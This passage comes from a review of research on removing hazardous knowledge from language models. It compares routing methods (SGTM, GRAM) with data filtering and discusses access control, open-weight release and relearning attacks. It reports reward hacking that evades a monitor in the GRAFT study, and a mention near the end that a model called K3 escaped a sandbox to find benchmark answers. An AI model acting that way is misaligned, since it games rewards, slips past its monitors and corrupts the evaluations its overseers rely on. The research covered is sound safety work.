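| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million |

*Results from Shilov and colleagues. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could predict the text equally well with 38% less training compute. A negative penalty means that the method did better than ordinary training. The related fields are medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.*

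SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the related fields. It was also much harder to reverse than RMU, which is applied to finished models and was undone by training on only 13 million biology tokens. But SGTM was at best as hard to reverse as filtering. Because it did worse on general knowledge than either filter, Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models stopped early enough to match its general knowledge. In that comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the removal was superficial.

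The 5–6% penalty also understates the disadvantage of choosing SGTM over a filter, because it compares SGTM with a model trained on all the data. The filtered models beat that model on general knowledge by the equivalent of 10–15% more compute, because none of their training was on the forget set. This advantage would probably be smaller for a rarer subject.

Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because models this small can't give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

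### The case for filtering

Filtering requires no changes to the network or the training code, and it saves the compute that training on the discarded text would use. Major developers already use some form of it. If the classifier catches all the dangerous text, there is no missed text for routing to compensate for. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by varying the rate of labelling errors in their Spanish experiment. Filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only when it caught all the Spanish, but the filtered model did better on English at most error rates.

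Real classifiers are far from perfect. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology, built by O'Brien and colleagues, that caught 98% of hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data, and a less aggressive threshold would have let more hazardous documents through.

Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces this trade-off. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents so that a model would learn biology but not medicine. They used a small classifier to mark the medical tokens. During training, they ignored the model's errors on those tokens and, in one version, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the model kept more biology than with document filtering. The classifier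 used only a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the tokens worsened medical prediction as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. On the same scale, SGTM's 99% penalty on biology is a factor of about 100.

The figures come from different subjects and model sizes, so they don't prove that token filtering removes more than SGTM. Rathi and Radford also note that loss can favour a method that acts on it directly, so they tested their models on medical exam questions too. The filtered models scored close to chance on two of the three tests. Token filtering still seems much harder for SGTM to beat than the whole-article filters in the Wikipedia experiment.

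Ignoring the errors on a token is a special case of gradient routing in which the mask stops every update. SGTM stops every update except those to the forget block. Comparing the two on the same text, with the same imperfect labels, would show how much the forget block adds. Routing could also use token labels, as it did in Cloud and colleagues' 2024 work.

The two groups also disagree about larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to need better classifiers as models grow, because research on data poisoning has found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale, and that even a poor classifier could work if they set it to flag more text and had enough compute to make up for the useful text lost. Their results seem more relevant to ordinary labelling mistakes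 than the poisoning research does, since attackers write poisoned documents specifically to have an effect. But Rathi and Radford studied medicine, which is a broad subject, and a few missed documents might matter more when the danger lies in a handful of specific facts.

*DETER* (2026), a later paper on making models harder to retrain, accepts that SGTM can outperform filtering when labels are imperfect, but uses filtering as its main baseline. Filtering is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants a single model, but Roland and colleagues produced several versions from one training run, with results close to filtering's.

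### The alignment tax

When Cloud and colleagues presented gradient routing on the forum, they said the research was most likely to fail because of too high an alignment tax, which separating entangled capabilities can raise. One commenter doubted that such methods could ever cost less than ten times as much as ordinary training, but could imagine methods derived from them becoming essential to AI safety by 2030. Another worried that gradient routing needed too much tuning for anyone to adopt it.

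Cloud was more hopeful. He gave "a reasonable chance (say, 40%)" that a modest configuration change would make localization much more stable and reduce the tax, both before and after ablation. He thought his colleagues would put the chance lower. Without such an improvement, he saw no point in scaling up the method. One change he was considering was masking parameters instead of activations.

SGTM made that change, and its results after ablation largely support him. In the Wikipedia experiment, the 2024 version finished training at about the level a weakly filtered model reached a fifth of the way through its own run. That suggests the 2024 version needed roughly five times as much training, compared with 5–6% more for SGTM on general knowledge. SGTM's 38% penalty on related fields is still large, and it supports shash42's argument that separating knowledge prevents useful sharing between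 subjects.

The forecast has held up less well for the model before ablation. With the standard settings, the full SGTM model had an 85% penalty on biology, so it would be of little use to a biologist with access to it. Shilov and colleagues reduced this to 30% by masking fewer updates, with almost no loss of performance on other subjects. But the ablated model then retained more biology, with a penalty of 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter. They have not yet found settings that give both a strong full model and removal as thorough as filtering.

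The Wikipedia results support Sanderson's view that filtering performs better, at least on general knowledge. Routing makes more sense when missed documents are a serious risk and the developer is willing to lose some general performance for better removal, but nobody has yet measured how much SGTM loses at commercial scale.

### Routing unwanted behaviour

Cloud's team had earlier tried and failed to use Expand, Route, Ablate as a fine-tuning method for removing knowledge from a finished model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, a project that Turner and Cloud advised, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing after pretraining to a different problem. They try to isolate reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developer did not intend, while the model is still learning it. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to a frozen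 model, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When an imperfect monitor flags an attempt as a hack, only the forget adapter learns from it. Otherwise both learn. The developer deletes the forget adapter at the end. Because the monitor never changes the reward, the model earns no extra reward by hiding its behaviour from it.

Penalising an 8-billion-parameter model for flagged hacks taught it to use a kind the monitor couldn't detect, which appeared in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, the rate for all kinds of hack fell from 4.7% at the start of training to 1.6% at the end, and the model's success rate on the intended task rose by about 16 percentage points. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, Ward and colleagues labelled only a fifth of the hacks in the training data. The resulting model never hacked on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to, while a model trained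 on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time when given that prompt. That experiment used one training run per method, and most methods had low hacking rates without the prompt.

GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than penalties. If the model hacks on every attempt, there is no good behaviour to reinforce, and some useful skills may end up in the adapter that the developer deletes. GRAFT can also fail to remove hacks that differ too much from those the monitor catches.

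The evidence that GRAFT works through absorption is weak. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, the undetectable hacks never became common during training, so there was little for the forget adapter to absorb. The model was already earning reward from detectable hacks, so training did little to push it toward others. This lack of exploration can't explain the 32-billion-parameter result, because the training data there were fixed. But in exploratory tests on small models, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had seen with Spanish.

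## What removable knowledge would do for access control and open-weight release

If a developer filters virology out of the training data, neither vaccine researchers nor would-be attackers can get it from the model, and if the developer leaves it in, both can. Roland and colleagues call this the dual-use dilemma. They propose access control, in which a vetted biosecurity lab would get a model with virology knowledge and everyone else would get one without it.

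Companies already restrict access, but mostly to whole models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Everyone else also missed out on any improvements in harmless subjects. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This is less coarse, because other requests still go to the stronger model. But the safeguards have to recognise risky requests, and the stronger model still has the knowledge to answer any they miss.

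Finer control requires versions of a model that differ only in their knowledge of the restricted subject. A developer could train a separate model on filtered data for each kind of customer, but training several leading models costs too much. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant to produce all the versions in a single training run.

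### How GRAM works

Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each dual-use subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the core and of whichever modules are on:

output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(x)

Here x is the layer's input, and mᵢ is 1 when module i is on and 0 when it is off. Setting mᵢ to 0 after training should remove that module's subject from the model.

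When a batch of training text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the batch. The core and the rest of the shared network learn from only some virology batches, about half of them in the main experiment. (Anthropic's summary simplifies this by describing the shared weights as frozen on such text.)

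The core is always active and learning on batches of general text. In the main experiment, one randomly chosen module was also active and learning in a fifth of these batches. This trains the core to work both with and without the modules.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure each model against a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. They record how the baseline's loss on each subject falls during training and fit a curve to it. For any other model, they use the curve to find the point at which the baseline had the same loss:

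compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach its own final loss

In one test, GRAM scored 0.60 on dual-use text with its modules deleted, meaning it predicted that text about as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. On the scale used for SGTM, the earlier routing method, this is a 40% penalty. A developer wants a low score on subjects the model shouldn't know and a score near 1 on everything else.

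A ratio of 0.60 does not mean the model has 60% of the baseline's virology knowledge, because loss falls more slowly as training goes on and a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing English. Even a model that never saw a subject can therefore have a high ratio on it, as Roland and colleagues found when they tried GRAM on children's stories and made four of the 48 topics removable.

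| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

*Compute ratios for models with about 26 million parameters, from Roland and colleagues. LoRA here means training a model on filtered data, freezing it, and then training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each removable topic. MaxEnt is unlearning applied to a finished model.*

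The story experiments also showed a tradeoff between isolating the removable topics and performing well on the kept ones. When the core never learned from the removable topics, the ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on kept ones. When it always learned from them, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04. The developer has to choose a setting between the two.

### The test on dual-use subjects

For the more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a less common programming language, stood in for specialised or proprietary code.

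Deleting GRAM's modules removed these subjects about as well as filtering did. GRAM stayed close to the baseline on general text and did slightly better than filtering on the subjects it kept. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect, as unlearning in finished models often does.

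LoRA did as well as GRAM in this test, which weakens the case for a new pretraining method. Adapters are a familiar tool, and a developer who already filters training data could use one to restore virology knowledge for trusted customers. Roland and colleagues call the two methods similar here, though they think the small amount of dual-use data favoured LoRA. GRAM's advantages appeared in two further experiments, on combining subjects and on missing labels.

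A GRAM model with four modules has 16 configurations, because each module can be on or off. With all four on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, whereas LoRA got worse in every subject when all its adapters were active. The main results cover six of the 16 configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. The pairs and triples are unlikely to fail, but a developer would want to check them before selling access to them. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module up gradually, which would allow partial access to a subject. When they increased the number of removable topics in the story setting from four to 20, removal became only modestly weaker.

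Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler had earlier suggested another use for such configurations, in systems where several AI agents work together. Each agent would have only the capabilities its part of the job requires, so a developer could be more confident about what it could do. The two left open whether this would reduce performance too much.

### Missing labels

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on a 400-million-parameter model by hiding the labels of half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the shared network learned any virology in that half. GRAM trained the core and all four modules on the unlabelled data. After the modules were deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on dual-use text was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering.

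This is GRAM's best result in the paper, and it fits the absorption found in earlier gradient routing work. But Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the baseline MLP's width to 1.25% to get good performance, so a developer might need to know roughly how many labels are missing before choosing a design. The researchers also hid labels at random, as in the 2024 story experiment, and list non-random errors as an open question.

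Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model. Commercial models also go through extensive training after pretraining to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would preserve the separation or erode it.

### Whether removal improves with scale

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data along with model size. They compared versions that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell, both before and after retraining, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering throughout. The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's unusually good virology score at 5 billion parameters probably came from a change in how the team combined training updates. For GRAM, the team made that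 change only at that size.

The trend after retraining is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every size, while the original training data for each subject grew from about 2.4 million tokens to about 250 million. The attack data therefore fell from roughly a fifth of the baseline's training data on the subject to about a five-hundredth. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is expected for this reason. A fixed budget fairly models an attacker with only a few hundred papers, but not one who can download most of the published literature.

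The trend before retraining has a different problem, because the ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. A large baseline learns more about nuclear physics than a small one, so a large model without the nuclear module can fall further behind its baseline and still be better at nuclear physics than any smaller model. Roland and colleagues confirm that larger models remain better in absolute terms at the capabilities they are supposed to lack. For a company deciding whether a model is safe to offer, the absolute level matters more. The scaling results are good evidence that GRAM keeps pace with filtering up to 5 billion parameters, but they are not evidence that larger models end up less dangerous.

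### Open-weight release

A company that hosts its own model can keep the virology module and choose who can use it, but anyone who downloads published weights gets everything in them. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before release, so that a developer could publish a restricted version and keep the full one for trusted customers. No one has tried this on a model near the frontier.

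Their retraining test covers only a limited attacker, and they expect one with a larger budget to recover some of the capability even from a filtered model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on larger attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, while a gentler version sent some of those documents to a classifier to be rechecked. Neither filter noticeably reduced unrelated abilities.

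They then retrained the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, going through the papers twice. That is around 300 times as much distinct text as Roland and colleagues used per subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining throughout, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added to a finished model within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

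These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to publish weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a determined group could easily exceed that. GRAM behaved like filtering under a small attack and may do the same under a large one, but unlike a filtered model, its core learns from some of the dual-use text. Someone should run O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a GRAM model before a developer relies on GRAM for a release.

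Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has applied filtering to a far larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company measured the effect by giving the model a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, then allowing it three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run arbitrary code. A version trained with the cyber-related material included succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released model on 81.0%.

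The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeds on four-fifths of such tasks, which makes it very good at hacking. Its predecessor, K3, scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot said it only wanted to keep its open weights from pushing the frontier of hacking ability beyond what the best closed models could already do. It also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that gets little attention.

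Moonshot's filtering achieved less than O'Brien and colleagues' did for at least two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so the filtering could not undo anything K3 had learned in its original pretraining. The tests also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues mostly asked factual questions about biology, while Moonshot's model had to carry out an attack, which draws on general programming skill as well as knowledge of security.

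### Working out or looking up what is missing

A capable model may not need to learn something in training if it can look it up or work it out. O'Brien and colleagues tested the easier case by supplying the information directly. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well with the abstract. Circuit breaking made them worse at using it, but all the defences failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

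Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler reply that having to derive the information makes a model less effective and easier to monitor. The test doesn't contradict this, because answering a question from a passage that contains the answer is much easier than planning a project from scattered papers. O'Brien and colleagues add that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model. That seems less reassuring now that models can search for long periods on their own. Constantin notes that in August 2026, K3 escaped a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online.

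The reply's point about monitoring also applies only to hosted models. A person running a downloaded model can give it any papers they like without being monitored. For open weights, the reply depends entirely on the model being worse at using what it looks up.

For a hosted model, the same ability allows another form of access control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge. This would be simpler than GRAM, and Roland and colleagues did not include it in their comparisons. But if Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler are right that models use knowledge less well when they have to look it up, the biosecurity lab would get a worse assistant from a database than from a virology module.

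### Entanglement

Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. In a simple example, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. It could also reconstruct 5 to 9 accurately, though it had never seen them. Filtering the higher digits out of the training data had not stopped the network from learning to reconstruct them, and using a removable module would not have stopped it either.

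One reply is that human expertise can be surprisingly narrow. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler give the example of a pure mathematician who struggles to learn a programming language, and they hope models can be similarly narrow. Access control also makes some entanglement easier to tolerate. If deleting the virology module also removes some ordinary biology, vetted biologists can still use the module, so a developer can cut more broadly than with a single filtered model. The public would still lose help with that ordinary biology, as would everyone who downloads an open-weight version.

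How serious the problem is probably depends on the subject. Facts about particular viruses may be fairly easy to isolate, but hacking looks much harder. Moonshot traced K3.1 Pro's growing hacking ability to security material at two stages of training and removed that material from both, but about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained. Either the filters missed a great deal or training a model to program well also makes it good at breaking programs. GRAM's success with cybersecurity does not show which explanation is right, because Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted research papers on computer security and related fields. No one has tested whether deleting a module stops a model from writing a working exploit.
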